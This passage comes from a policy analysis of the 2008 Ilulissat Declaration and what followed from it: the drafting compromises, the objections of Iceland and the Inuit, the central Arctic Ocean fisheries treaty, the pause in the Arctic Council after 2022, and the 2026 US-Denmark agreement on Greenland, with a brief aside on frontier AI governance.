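The discussion also led to a more concrete result, negotiations on joint search and rescue. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, revived an old Russian proposal for it. Negroponte had come prepared to support talks on an agreement between the five and perhaps others. Støre suggested taking the proposal to the Arctic Council instead, and the other ministers agreed, so the three states Denmark had not invited would take part in the negotiations.

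### What the drafting removed

Denmark had planned to name UNCLOS as the legal framework for the Arctic. The United States objected because it had not ratified the Convention, so the negotiators wrote "the law of the sea" instead. Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen base their account of these changes on Danish ministry papers and Petersen's *The Arctic as a new arena for Danish foreign policy* (2009).

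The change made little difference in public. Møller told the closing press conference that the five had committed themselves to the framework of UNCLOS, and Nunatsiaq News' *We see no need to develop new comprehensive regime* reported to readers in northern Canada that they had pledged to use it. But the vaguer phrase gave the United States more legal freedom. A state outside UNCLOS can argue about which of its provisions have become customary law, and lawyers disagree about whether such a state may submit a continental shelf claim to the UNCLOS commission.

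The United States also objected to early drafts that emphasised Article 234 of the Convention, which lets coastal states regulate pollution from ships in ice-covered waters. Canada can use the article to justify its control of the Northwest Passage, and Russia its control of the sea route along its northern coast. The United States disputes most of their claims to these waters and wants free navigation. The negotiators compromised by mentioning protection of the marine environment, "including ice-covered areas", without citing the article, so each government could interpret the phrase in its own way. When a journalist asked whether the declaration would change the dispute between the United States and Canada over the Northwest Passage, Canada's minister Gary Lunn said that was a different issue.

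A third change replaced the drafts' term "indigenous peoples", which can imply special rights under international law, with "local inhabitants and indigenous communities". The United States opposed the original term at Ilulissat. In 2007 it and Canada had also been two of only four countries to vote against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which 144 countries supported.

These edits show that even in a small founding group, the most reluctant member can weaken a declaration. The Arctic Five needed unanimity, so the United States was able to remove the references that would have made their reaffirmation more precise.

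### Did the declaration end the treaty idea?

Møller wrote soon after the meeting that the declaration should end all talk of a race for the North Pole. The declaration does not seem to have had a quick effect on the proposal for an Arctic treaty, though earlier studies often assumed that it had weakened or killed it. The European Parliament called for negotiations on a treaty more than four months after Ilulissat, and Parltrack gives the vote as 597 to 23, with 41 abstentions. In 2009 some members of the Parliament proposed a stronger resolution, warning that the different jurisdictions in the Arctic could cause major conflicts. Agence Europe's *Commission, Council and MEPs differ over ways to protect the Arctic* reported that the Parliament had postponed the vote until May. The resolution's supporters later withdrew it under pressure from the European Commission and the EU's member governments.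 The Parliament did not adopt an Arctic resolution that dropped the call for a treaty until January 2011. Several NGOs moderated their demands over roughly the same years.

Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen attribute the decline to several causes, including the declaration. The Arctic Council also became more effective while Norway, Denmark and Sweden chaired it in turn from 2006 to 2013 and pursued a common programme. It gained a permanent secretariat, and its eight members used it to negotiate two binding treaties. The 2011 agreement makes each state responsible for search and rescue in part of the Arctic. The 2013 oil-pollution agreement requires the states to maintain systems for responding to spills, notify one another and help when asked.

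The IMO meanwhile replaced its guidelines with a binding Polar Code, which it developed between 2009 and 2015. The Code has applied to new ships since January 2017 and to older ones since January 2018. It regulates ship design, emergency equipment, voyage planning, crew training and the discharge of waste. Environmental groups and insurers complained that it did not go far enough, but supporters of an Arctic treaty saw it as progress.

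Lobbying also mattered. Norway and, to a lesser extent, Denmark supplied information to the European Commission, which started developing its Arctic policy almost from scratch in about 2008. One leading Commission official complained of feeling "surrounded by Norwegians". Sweden also used its EU presidency in late 2009 to shape the Commission's position. The Commission, which had never favoured a treaty, in turn helped moderate the Parliament's position.

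The Parliament dropped its demand in January 2011, before the eight states signed the search-and-rescue agreement that May and the oil-pollution agreement two years later. The Polar Code took effect later still. Completed treaties therefore cannot explain the Parliament's change of mind, but the prospect of them might, since talks on rescue and shipping were already under way. Lobbying fits the dates better, although the evidence for it comes mostly from earlier research on EU policy, not from the study's own interviews.

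The declaration's own influence is clearest in three reports that experts wrote for the environmental organisation WWF in 2009 and 2010. They argued that a global treaty on the Antarctic model would bring few concrete benefits over a more limited agreement and would not be acceptable to the coastal states. EU institutions also considered likely resistance from the Arctic Five when they designed their policy. The declaration had made that resistance plain, which probably discouraged supporters of a treaty more than the legal argument did.

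Calls for a treaty also put pressure on the Arctic states to fill the gaps themselves. Binding rules did follow the declaration, but they came from the eight members of the Arctic Council and the much larger membership of the IMO, not from the Arctic Five as a group. It is impossible to know whether these rules were better than a treaty would have been. Some NGOs argue that the coastal states' hold on the region blocked more effective solutions, while others consider such solutions unrealistic.

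James Stavridis, a former NATO commander, still called for an Arctic treaty in 2015. The European Parliament had returned in 2014 to a narrower version of the idea, a protected area around the North Pole that could exclude oil companies and industrial fishing fleets. MarineLink's *Arctic Sanctuary Sought Around North Pole* contrasted the Parliament's vote with the earlier resistance of Norway, Denmark, Canada and Russia to permanent protection.

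### Iceland's objections

Iceland began to protest in 2007, when it sent formal notes to all five governments. It called the distinction between coastal and non-coastal states arbitrary. It pointed out that Norway borders the Arctic Ocean only if one counts the fisheries zone around its Svalbard islands, and that Russia and the United States dispute the legality of that zone. Iceland also has large fishing interests and did not want the five to take up fisheries without it. It did not object to the five discussing the seabed, but it could not see why they needed to cooperate on climate change, search and rescue, and economic development, which the Arctic Council already handled.

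The Danes responded by limiting the meeting to states "bordering on the Arctic Ocean". Iceland's northern coast is on the Greenland Sea, which some definitions include in the Arctic Ocean and others don't, so choosing the narrow definition excluded Iceland without justifying the exclusion. Even some of the coastal states did not understand why Iceland could not come, and feared the meeting would cause needless offence.

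The five also assured Iceland that Ilulissat was a one-time event. At the press conference, Møller said that the declaration applied only to them and that they did not "substitute" for the Arctic Council, and Støre promised to share the results with all the Council's members. In the closed session, however, Møller had said that they could not rule out further meetings. According to another leaked cable cited by Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen, American delegates complained to the Norwegians that the Council was ineffective and suggested that a smaller group might be better for political discussions. Iceland had reason to be suspicious, and it turned out to be right about fisheries.

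### The Inuit objections

The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit in Greenland, Canada, Alaska and Russia, argued that international relations in the Arctic were not "the sole preserve" of states. In *A Circumpolar Inuit Declaration on Sovereignty in the Arctic*, adopted in April 2009, it complained that the coastal states had relied on international law to settle sovereignty disputes while ignoring the instruments that protect indigenous rights, and had failed to include Inuit "in a manner comparable to Arctic Council deliberations". Duane Smith, the president of the council's Canadian branch, found it incredible that states were asking one another who owned the Arctic without asking Inuit.

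The coastal states could reply that they had not ignored Inuit entirely. The organisation's vice-chair, Aqqaluk Lynge, told ministers in a presentation at Ilulissat that "we are not afraid of anything when we are included in the response". Greenland, where most people are Inuit, co-hosted the meeting, and its ministers spoke on almost every subject. Lunn agreed that indigenous people should be involved in decisions, but said that only sovereign states could handle claims to the continental shelf.

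This reply was incomplete. A guest speaker has no say over a text that governments have already negotiated, whereas the Arctic Council must fully consult its permanent participants before it decides. Greenland's government also could not simply stand in for other Inuit, because it hoped that Greenland might become a state and so had its own reasons to want an Arctic run by states. Greenland's place at later meetings was uncertain too. When a journalist asked whether it would be invited to those held elsewhere, Lavrov only thanked Denmark for organising this one.

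The Inuit leaders' declaration proposed building on existing institutions such as the Arctic Council, rather than an Antarctic-style treaty. It also proposed building on the UNCLOS provision for ice-covered waters, which the United States had kept out of the Ilulissat text. Some environmental groups wanted to turn the Arctic into a sanctuary, which many indigenous groups would have opposed. Greenpeace told Reuters that it was "insane" to treat the melting ice as a chance to divide up fossil fuels (*Arctic Claimants Say They Will Obey UN Rules*). Iceland wanted a seat in an order still run by states. The critics disagreed so much about what should replace the Arctic Five that they never presented the five states with a shared alternative.

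### The failure at Chelsea and the turn to narrower tasks

In March 2010 Canada invited the other four coastal states to a second meeting, at Chelsea in Quebec, despite earlier assurances that Ilulissat would not be repeated. Canada proposed another declaration, but several of the other governments feared a new text would undermine what they had agreed in 2008. The states and organisations left out condemned the meeting.

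American policy had also changed. George W. Bush's administration had considered using the Arctic Five as an alternative to the Arctic Council, but Barack Obama's administration preferred the Council, partly because indigenous organisations had a place there. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton left the Chelsea meeting without attending the scheduled press conference. In her prepared remarks she said that significant discussions on the Arctic should include "those who have legitimate interests in the region". The United States had no binding commitment to a permanent group of five, so a change of government was enough to end American support for it.

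After the Chelsea meeting, officials from the five states continued to meet on practical matters, mainly the continental shelf and fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. They issued the Oslo Declaration on fishing in 2015, then opened talks with outsiders. Most critics still opposed the group in principle but were willing to work with it on these subjects. The criticism may have faded largely because the five gave up most of what had provoked it.

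The Arctic states kept their word on the continental shelf. By early 2018 Denmark and Russia had submitted Arctic claims to the Convention's commission, and Canada was preparing one. The three had followed the legal procedure and cooperated to strengthen one another's submissions. But there is little evidence that the declaration caused this behaviour. The Convention already required them to follow that procedure, and Canada and Denmark were mapping the seabed together before the Ilulissat meeting.

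### How agreeing first gave the five leverage

The Arctic Five gave up on becoming a political forum, but their ability to agree among themselves still gave them an advantage in wider talks. Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen, drawing on work by Andreas Kuersten, describe how the group can settle its position before those talks begin and then negotiate as a bloc. The other participants have to respond to an existing text, and to change it they have to persuade five governments to reopen their compromise.

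The five have an advantage in the Arctic Council because they can take a matter to their own group. The Council decides by consensus, so Finland, Iceland or Sweden can block a proposal however many states support it. But a veto may only lead the five to decide without the state that used it. That state may therefore accept terms it dislikes to keep some influence, much as Mexico did in Gruber's account of North American free trade. The threat to decide alone can affect the talks even if the five never carry it out. Carrying it out would anger the other members and damage a forum that the five also need.

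There is fairly little evidence for this leverage. The main example is the fishing talks, where the text the five had agreed in Oslo served as the starting point for negotiations with five other parties. For the Arctic Council, Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen describe what the group could do but cite no case in which it prevailed.

The five states' leverage also depends on the subject. They can manage the seabed off their own coasts largely without outsiders, because international law gives them exclusive rights there. They have no such rights over fishing on the high seas. If the five alone had agreed to keep their vessels out of the central Arctic Ocean, fleets from China, Japan or South Korea could have fished there without competition. The five could write the first draft of an agreement, but protecting the fish required the consent of states they had left out.

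## How outsiders gained a part in Arctic decisions

China, Japan and South Korea are non-voting observers in the Arctic Council. Under the treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, any of them can block a decision, just as Russia or the United States can. The European Union is also a full party to that treaty, although the Council has never settled whether to make it even an observer. The Arctic states could run the Council without outsiders, but to keep fishing fleets away from the North Pole they needed the governments that controlled those fleets.

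### Observers in the Arctic Council

By 2009 six European countries already had observer status at the Arctic Council, and China, Italy, South Korea and the EU were asking for it. The Council's eight members postponed a decision and drew up criteria, which their ministers adopted at Nuuk in May 2011. The Council expects applicants to recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction in the region, and to recognise that an extensive legal framework, notably the law of the sea, applies to the Arctic Ocean. Other criteria cover respect for indigenous cultures, Arctic expertise, and willingness to help pay for the work of indigenous organisations.

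The criteria's wording on the legal framework comes almost directly from the Ilulissat Declaration, a non-binding statement in which five states gave their view of the law in 2008. Three years later, other governments had to endorse that view to get a seat. Iceland agreed to the criteria, which suggests that it had objected more to being excluded from Ilulissat than to what the five states wrote there.

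The applicants gave up fairly little by making this concession. Every state the Council admitted in 2013 was already a party to UNCLOS, unlike the United States, which helped to set the criteria. A government that recognises Canada's sovereignty in general terms can still dispute Canada's control of the Northwest Passage. The law of the sea also protects outsiders. In its 2018 Arctic policy, China accepted that states outside the region have no territorial sovereignty there, then listed the rights they do have, including fishing on the high seas. Observers probably did give up the chance to campaign for a treaty on the Antarctic model.

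In May 2013, at a meeting in Kiruna, Sweden, the Arctic Council ministers admitted China, India, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as observers. Switzerland followed in 2017, bringing the number of non-Arctic observer states to thirteen.

Observers attend meetings and contribute mainly to the working groups, where the Council does its scientific work. They can propose a project only through an Arctic state or an indigenous organisation, and normally cannot provide more of the funding than the Arctic states do. The chair of a working group may let them speak after the members and the indigenous organisations, but at ministerial meetings they can only submit written statements. They have no part in decisions, and they keep their status only as long as the eight members agree.

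The EU's application shows how easily one member can delay an outsider's admission. In 2013 the ministers received it favourably but postponed the final decision until they all agreed that certain concerns had been resolved. Canada objected to the EU's ban on seal products, which had hurt Inuit hunters. Canada and the EU settled that dispute in 2014, but by then the EU had imposed sanctions on Russia for annexing Crimea, and Russia would not approve the application. The EU still has no formal status, but it follows the Council's meetings and helps finance some of its projects.

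### Why the five could not close the high seas

The waters at the centre of the Arctic Ocean cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, slightly more than the Mediterranean. They are high seas, open to ships from any state, and in general only the state whose flag a ship flies can order it to stop. The law of the sea requires states to cooperate in conserving fish on the high seas but mostly lets them decide how. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission could set rules for part of the area, but most of it had no such body.

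The five coastal states could restrain only their own ships. Ryder points out in *The Declaration Concerning the Prevention of Unregulated High Seas Fishing* that other states could have challenged any wider ban as contrary to the freedom of fishing.

### From an American proposal to the Oslo Declaration

The United States wanted a treaty on Arctic fishing before the five Arctic coastal states had written anything on the subject. In 2008 Congress passed a resolution calling for one, which President Bush signed, and the government soon closed its own waters north of Alaska to nearly all commercial fishing. Balton describes what followed in *The Arctic Fisheries Agreement Enters into Force*. He chaired the negotiations as an American ambassador, so his account is favourable. The United States first approached Russia and Canada, and later Norway and Denmark. Russia doubted that an agreement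 was necessary, or even desirable.

Officials from the five held their first meeting devoted to fisheries in Oslo in June 2010. The Arctic Council had discussed the subject, but Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen consider it a poor place to negotiate, because Finland and Sweden had little at stake and had handed their powers over fisheries to the EU, and several of the governments whose fleets mattered most were not yet even observers. Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen also think it was more feasible to start with a few states that all had an interest in Arctic fish than to open talks with all the fishing powers at once.

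In February 2014 the five agreed on the main points of a declaration and planned to finish it by June. They signed it more than a year late, on 16 July 2015. Ryder thinks the crisis over Crimea most likely caused the delay, though he doesn't rule out disagreement about the text.

In the *Declaration Concerning the Prevention of Unregulated High Seas Fishing* (2015), usually called the Oslo Declaration, the five recalled the existing duty to cooperate and went beyond it by agreeing to let their ships fish commercially in the area only under a regional organisation or arrangement that manages fishing to recognised international standards. They also promised joint research and coordinated surveillance, and looked forward to "a broader process" that would produce commitments from all interested states.

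Many journalists reported that the five states had banned fishing. Ryder and Molenaar, in *The Oslo Declaration on High Seas Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean*, both reject that description. The commitments are political, cover only the five states' own ships, and allow fishing under a suitable organisation. Some of the five belonged to the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission and could probably have fished in the part of the area it covered without breaking their promise. The declaration was also loosely drafted and, read literally, required only that an organisation have a mandate to manage fishing properly, whether or not it did so.

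### Ten governments negotiate a treaty

The broader process began in Washington in December 2015, when the five met China, the EU, Iceland, Japan and South Korea. Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Icelandic experts had already attended a scientific meeting on Arctic fish stocks in April 2015, three months before the five signed their declaration, according to *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*, a web page by NOAA, the American ocean agency.

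The ten governments met six times in two years. After the fifth session, in Reykjavik, the chairman reported that only a few key provisions remained open, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *International Officials Close to Agreement to Protect Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries* (2017). The negotiators finished that November. In October 2018 they signed the treaty at Ilulissat, where the five had rejected a comprehensive new regime ten years earlier.

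The treaty could enter into force only after all ten had approved it, so any of them could have blocked it. Russia ratified first, despite its doubts. China was the last to approve it, in May 2021, and the treaty took effect on 25 June.

### What survived from the Oslo text

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* has the full text of the treaty. The negotiators kept the central rule from the Oslo declaration but added a good deal to it.

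| | Oslo Declaration (2015) | Treaty (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fishing | Only under a regional organisation or arrangement | The same, or under interim rules that the parties may adopt once talks on such a body have begun |
| Research | A joint programme to understand the ecosystems | A joint programme, due within two years, which must also examine whether sustainable fishing is possible |
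| Exploratory fishing | No separate rule | Only under joint rules, due within three years |
| Decisions | No procedure | Consensus on any question that a party considers substantive |
| Duration | No end date | 16 years, then extensions of five years unless a party objects |
| Withdrawal | At any time | At six months' notice |
| Disputes | No procedure | The procedures of a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, which can lead to a binding ruling |
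| Other states | Encouragement to take similar measures | Encouragement, lawful steps to deter their ships, and accession by invitation |

The negotiators also tightened the central rule. Under the treaty, a party may let its ships fish only under measures that a regional body has adopted to manage the stocks sustainably, whereas previously it was enough for the body to have a mandate.

The newcomers' influence is clearest in the treaty's duration. Balton reports that the five coastal states wanted to keep the area closed for longer, while the others, particularly the Asian governments and the EU, wanted a shorter period. What happens when the period ends may matter more than its length. Until 2037, the parties can set up a new body to manage fishing, or adopt interim rules, only if none of them objects. Any coastal state can therefore keep the area closed to the other parties' fleets, unless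 those parties withdraw or fish under an existing organisation's rules. After 2037, a single objection to an extension can end the treaty, which gives a veto to governments that want to fish.

Two other additions suit countries that hope to fish. The parties must use the research programme to find out whether there are stocks worth harvesting, which the five did not mention in Oslo, and they may agree on interim fishing rules before a permanent organisation exists. The newcomers probably asked for these terms, but Balton describes no dispute except the one over duration.

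The terms on indigenous peoples have a different origin, as Canada, Denmark and the United States included indigenous representatives in their delegations. The parties recalled the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in the preamble, and they must take indigenous knowledge into account in their research. Under Article 5, the parties "may" form committees in which indigenous representatives "may" participate, so Balton's claim that the treaty guarantees indigenous participation seems too strong.

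### Did the five merely fix the starting point?

Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen see the fishing talks as an example of the leverage the five states gain by agreeing among themselves first. The treaty offers some support for this view. Its parties adopted the Oslo rule and the definition of the area, noted the five states' "initiative" in the preamble, and recognised their "special responsibilities and special interests".

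However, the similarity between the two texts is weak evidence that the five had leverage, because governments with no ships in the area might have accepted the Oslo rule whoever had drafted it. Disagreements between the two groups are a better test, and neither group got what it wanted on how long the treaty would last. The five also gained no extra votes and no special right to amend the treaty.

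The main advantage the five states gained by starting early was probably that they chose the subject. By the time the others joined, the talks were about how to postpone fishing, not how to divide the catch. But the five could not dictate terms to states whose consent they needed.

The ten parties now control who else can join. A state needs their invitation and must have a "real interest" in the area. CAOFA (2025), the official report of that year's conference of the parties, lists the process for joining as an agenda item. Ships from countries outside the treaty may still fish in the area, subject to the general law of the sea and any lawful steps the parties take to deter them.

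### Why a binding agreement followed

The Oslo Declaration made a treaty easier to reach, but Congress had already called for one seven years earlier. American support lasted through three changes of president. Balton attributes this to unusual agreement at home, where Alaska's politicians, Native communities and fishing industry backed the same approach as scientists and environmental groups.

The lack of an existing fishery helped a great deal. No government had to bring ships home or compensate a company, and the United States was asking others to accept roughly what it already required of its own fleet off Alaska. In an interview published by Pew Charitable Trusts, a supporter of the treaty expected it to work better than some others because there was "no countervailing pressure" to start fishing right away. The ban on unregulated fishing has held so far, but the treaty's record is hard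 to judge because nobody had fished there commercially before it either. Frontier AI is a harder case because its developers already earn large revenues from the activity that a treaty would restrain.

The five could not stop at their own declaration because they needed outsiders' consent. Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen call an agreement without the other fishing powers "almost worthless". Balton said in ArcticToday's *A US diplomat who's long worked on Arctic issues leaves* that those powers negotiated because they believed fishing might one day be possible there. As parties, they will help decide when and on what terms it begins. Balton (2026) adds in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* that China, Japan and South Korea gained recognition as Arctic players.

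None of this required the agreement to be binding, and the ten governments could have signed a longer version of the Oslo Declaration instead. Although a party can leave the treaty at six months' notice, a state that stays cannot quietly reinterpret its promise, because another party can take it through the dispute procedures. That assurance is useful to governments that are giving up a possible future catch and want to know that their competitors are doing the same.

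Governments can also watch fishing vessels fairly well. The area is surrounded by waters where one of the five controls fishing, so a trawler has to cross those waters to reach it. A ship can switch off its tracking device, but satellite radar may still detect it, and it must eventually land its catch. Balton does not mention any of this as a reason for the treaty, and the parties have not yet had to catch a determined cheat. Still, a ban that others could not easily break in secret must have been easier to accept.

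### The treaty in operation

The parties have met every year since 2022, and Balton reports that Russian experts have taken part each time. The latest conference was in Brussels from 16 to 18 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting* (2026).

Research has moved faster than regulation. In 2024 the parties adopted a plan for carrying out the joint programme. The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2025) describes two phases. The first is two or three years of mapping what lives in the area, and the second is monitoring changes in where species live and how productive the ecosystem is.

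The parties have found it much harder to agree on exploratory fishing, which is fishing to test whether a commercial fishery would be feasible. The treaty required them to adopt rules for it by 25 June 2024. WWF's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait* reports that they could not agree on whether their conference should have to approve each fishing plan, how to enforce the rules, or which vulnerable ecosystems to protect. They gave themselves another year and missed that deadline too. A working group continued the talks in Tokyo in February 2026, where the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026) had no seat of its own and took part through the American, Canadian and Danish delegations. In June, Balton wrote that the parties were still developing the rules.

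Nobody may carry out exploratory fishing until the ten governments agree on rules, so the delay favours those who want the area left alone. WWF had argued that late rules would be better than weak ones. All ten governments missed the original, legally binding deadline, but none had reason to complain because they had all agreed to the extension.

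## How the Arctic pledges held after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 turned the other four signatories of the Ilulissat Declaration against Russia. From 2025 the United States pressed Denmark, which had hosted the 2008 meeting, to give up Greenland, and nobody seems to have cited the declaration in that dispute. The five states have still handled their seabed claims much as they promised, but their cooperation in the Arctic Council has shrunk to online meetings of specialists.

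### Seabed claims since 2018

Russia, Denmark and Canada all claim parts of the seabed around the Lomonosov Ridge, an underwater mountain chain that passes near the North Pole. Canada submitted its claim to the UNCLOS commission in 2019, after the other two. In 2021 Russia extended its claim up to the 200-mile zones of Canada and Greenland, and in December 2022 Canada extended its own towards Russia. The claims are ambitious, but all three governments made them through the procedure that UNCLOS requires.

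In February 2023, a year into the war, the commission accepted most of Russia's claim. Denmark and Canada had told it years earlier that they did not object to its examining the Russian submission, although it overlapped with theirs. The commission normally considers a disputed area only if every state involved consents, so after the invasion Denmark and Canada could have tried to withdraw their consent as an easy way to punish Russia. They didn't, but loyalty to the declaration may not be the reason, since each of them needs the same consent from Russia.

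Denmark's own claims are moving slowly. In *Arktisk redegørelse*, an annual report to parliament, Foreign Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen (2025) wrote that a delegation led by Greenland's government first met the commission's working group on 31 July 2025 to discuss the area south of Greenland. He expected the talks on Greenland's three areas, including the one around the Pole, to last at least ten years. Negotiations over any remaining overlaps would begin only after that. Russia, Denmark and Canada are therefore unlikely to have to give anything up near the Pole before 2035, and they have so far sacrificed little to keep the pledge of orderly settlement.

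Denmark and Canada settled a smaller dispute on 14 June 2022, when they signed an agreement dividing Hans Island, a bare rock between Greenland and Canada's Ellesmere Island. The agreement also settled boundaries in the Lincoln and Labrador Seas. Ministers presented it as a contrast to Russia's conduct in Ukraine. The Greenlandic, Canadian and Danish parliaments had all dealt with the agreement by December 2023, but Rasmussen reported in October 2025 that it was still not ratified, pending a common understanding on how to implement the new land border.

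Rasmussen described Denmark's preference for negotiating seabed boundaries directly as fully in line with the Ilulissat Declaration. But it is hard to see what the declaration added, because Denmark treated Iceland, which protested against it, the same way as Norway, which signed it. Once the commission had given its view on the seabed north of the Faroe Islands, Denmark signed boundary agreements with both countries on the same day in October 2019, and both are now in force.

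### The American limits of 2023

On 19 December 2023 the United States announced the outer limits of its continental shelf. They enclose about a million square kilometres, more than half of it in the Arctic. Because the United States had not joined UNCLOS, it did not wait for the commission's view. The State Department said it had applied the rules of Article 76 as customary law, and had prepared a file that it could submit to the commission later, whether or not it joined UNCLOS.

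Russia refused to recognise the limits and accused the United States of claiming rights under a convention whose duties it had not accepted. Russia objected mainly to the procedure, because the American and Russian claims stay on opposite sides of a line that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990. Canada's claim overlaps with the American one in the Beaufort Sea, and in September 2024 Canada and the United States set up a joint task force to negotiate the boundary there.

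The United States can say that it kept its 2008 pledge, because its negotiators persuaded the other states to write "the law of the sea" instead of naming UNCLOS. If the declaration had named UNCLOS, Russia could also have accused the United States of breaking a promise, though this would probably have changed very little. Under Article 76, a state's shelf limits become final and binding only if they are based on the commission's recommendations, and until then other governments are free to ignore the American limits.

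### The Arctic Council after the pause

At Ilulissat the five states had also promised to "continue to contribute actively to the work of the Arctic Council". On 3 March 2022, while Russia held the chair, the Council's seven other members announced that they were pausing their work in it, as Denmark's foreign minister told the Danish parliament that year. Canada, Denmark, Norway and the United States literally broke their promise, in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a war outside the Arctic. None of the four appears to have considered the 2008 declaration an obstacle.

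The seven restarted some projects without Russia later in 2022. Norway took over the chair from Russia at an online meeting in May 2023, and in February 2024 all eight states agreed that the six working groups could meet online again. Denmark has held the chair since May 2025. In October 2025, Rasmussen reported that there was still no political cooperation and the working groups could not yet meet in person.

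The working groups have produced some results. The biodiversity group completed an action plan for 2025 to 2035. A group of experts on soot and methane published a report urging further cuts, but could not agree to endorse it or to update the members' shared, voluntary target for soot.

The Council's political texts have also become thinner. Ministers used to adopt a long declaration every two years, setting out what the Council had done and what it should do next. At the handovers of 2023 and 2025, the eight states and the Indigenous organisations issued only statements. Officials adopted the 2025 statement, which mainly confirmed their support for the Council as the primary forum for Arctic cooperation. *Geopolitics of Continuity* (Middleton, 2025) examines these documents to judge how well the Council still functions. The war explains only part of the change. Ministers failed to agree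 on a declaration in 2019, when the United States refused to accept language on climate change, although they adopted one in 2021.

The pledge to cooperate on shipping through the IMO held up much better. In May 2023 the IMO extended parts of the Polar Code to fishing vessels, smaller cargo ships and private yachts, effective January 2026. The IMO has more than 170 members and can adopt such rules by vote, so a dispute among eight of them need not block adoption.

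Defence cooperation has moved to a group without Russia. The seven other Arctic states, all now in NATO, hold defence policy talks twice a year, which they formalised in May 2025. The group includes Finland, Iceland and Sweden, which Denmark had not invited to Ilulissat. Nikolai Korchunov, Russia's ambassador to Norway, told High North News that the lack of political dialogue was creating a vacuum that others would try to fill. His government has an obvious interest in ending its isolation, but contact has declined.

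### The dispute over Greenland

US President Donald Trump repeatedly demanded control of Greenland and would not rule out military or economic force to get it. Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen rejected annexation during an April 2025 visit to Nuuk, Greenland's capital, but called for closer defence cooperation with the United States, according to KSL's *'You cannot annex another country', Danish PM tells US over Greenland*. Seventeen months later, Denmark offered a treaty with much the same combination of closer defence cooperation and no annexation.

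The declaration offered little protection against such a demand. The five states had spoken of cooperation based on "mutual trust and transparency", but their declaration was about the ocean, and they made no promise to respect one another's land. Their pledge on "overlapping claims" did not apply either, because the United States had no legal claim to Greenland. In 1916 it had agreed not to object if Denmark extended its interests to the whole island.

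Danish governments had come to describe the declaration more broadly. Rasmussen (2024), in *Arktisk redegørelse*, called low tension and the declaration's principles of "peace, dialogue and cooperation" the cornerstone of Danish policy in the Arctic. A year later he still named low tension as an aim but no longer used the word "cornerstone", and mentioned the declaration only in connection with the seabed.

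Between the two reports, in June 2025, the Danish press discussed whether the declaration still meant anything. ArcticToday's *Danish PM Frederiksen declares the Ilulissat Declaration ‘dead’ amid rising Arctic tensions* went further than Frederiksen's quoted remarks, which include neither the word "dead" nor a formal withdrawal (a non-binding declaration has no procedure for one). She said she understood "the original desire for low tension" but that the world had changed, and she named Russia as the main threat. She also said nobody should be discussing the annexation of Greenland.

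The dispute became a crisis in January 2026. On 6 January, seven European leaders appealed to the UN Charter and to Denmark's membership of NATO in the *Joint statement on Greenland*, released by the Danish Prime Minister's Office. Polar Journal published the rest of the text, which also cites the 1951 defence agreement between Denmark and the United States. The leaders did not mention the Ilulissat Declaration, and no government appears to have invoked it against the American demands before or since. The Charter was the obvious choice because it prohibits the threat of force and binds every member of the UN.

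Talks on Greenland at the White House on 14 January ended in what a senior Danish official called a "fundamental disagreement" (Burrows, Ciobanu and Finley, *Denmark and Greenland agree to form working group*, 2026). A week later Trump backed down and claimed to have a framework for a deal, according to AFP's *Danish PM backs NATO 'permanent presence' around Greenland* (2026). After talks with NATO's secretary general, he said he had secured total and permanent access to Greenland, while Denmark insisted that sovereignty was not negotiable (Reuters, *Denmark, NATO seek to boost Arctic security amid Greenland crisis*, 2026). In February NATO brought its Arctic activities under a single command. NATO gave Trump something to accept in place of ownership, which the Arctic Five could not have done.

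### The agreement of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Trump, Frederiksen and Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, signed a binding agreement in New York that amends the 1951 agreement. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik, open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and propose others, subject to mutual agreement. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) reports that the United States also gains a say over sensitive foreign investment, and that Denmark and Greenland must ensure that an independent Greenland would stay in NATO. The agreement has no expiry date and can change only by mutual consent.

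In return, the United States reaffirmed Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity in the preamble to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*. The parties recalled the North Atlantic Treaty and even a 2004 joint declaration on Greenland's environment, but not the Ilulissat Declaration. The United States also accepted a reference to UNCLOS in this binding agreement's definition of Greenland's territorial waters, although in 2008 it had refused to have the convention named in a non-binding text.

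Denmark made concessions to get the United States to confirm something that was already law. How much it conceded is disputed. According to Știrile ProTV's *Pretențiile lui Trump legate de Groenlanda, „potolite” oficial de Parlamentul danez*, some experts think the agreement adds little to the military access the United States already had. But Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist in Copenhagen, expects the United States to use the agreement to demand more influence over security and strategic resources.

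Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes, with seven abstentions. The Danish parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none, and Fakti.bg's *Denmark ratifies agreement with the US on Greenland* (2026) notes that the US Senate did not have to vote. The agreement takes effect once Denmark formally notifies the United States that both parliaments have approved it. Libnanews' *Greenland* (2026) reported on the day of the Danish vote that the parliament did not say in its announcement that Denmark had sent the notification.

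### Would a treaty have held better?

Arguably, what remains of Arctic cooperation survived because it was informal. The Arctic Council is not based on a treaty, so seven governments could pause it with a press release and later reopen the working groups without expelling Russia or negotiating its return. A less generous view is that the 2008 pledges lasted only while nobody had a strong reason to break them. The record of other Arctic arrangements since the invasion helps to test both views.

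| Arrangement | Binding? | Since February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS procedure for seabed claims | Yes | Continued, including for Russia |
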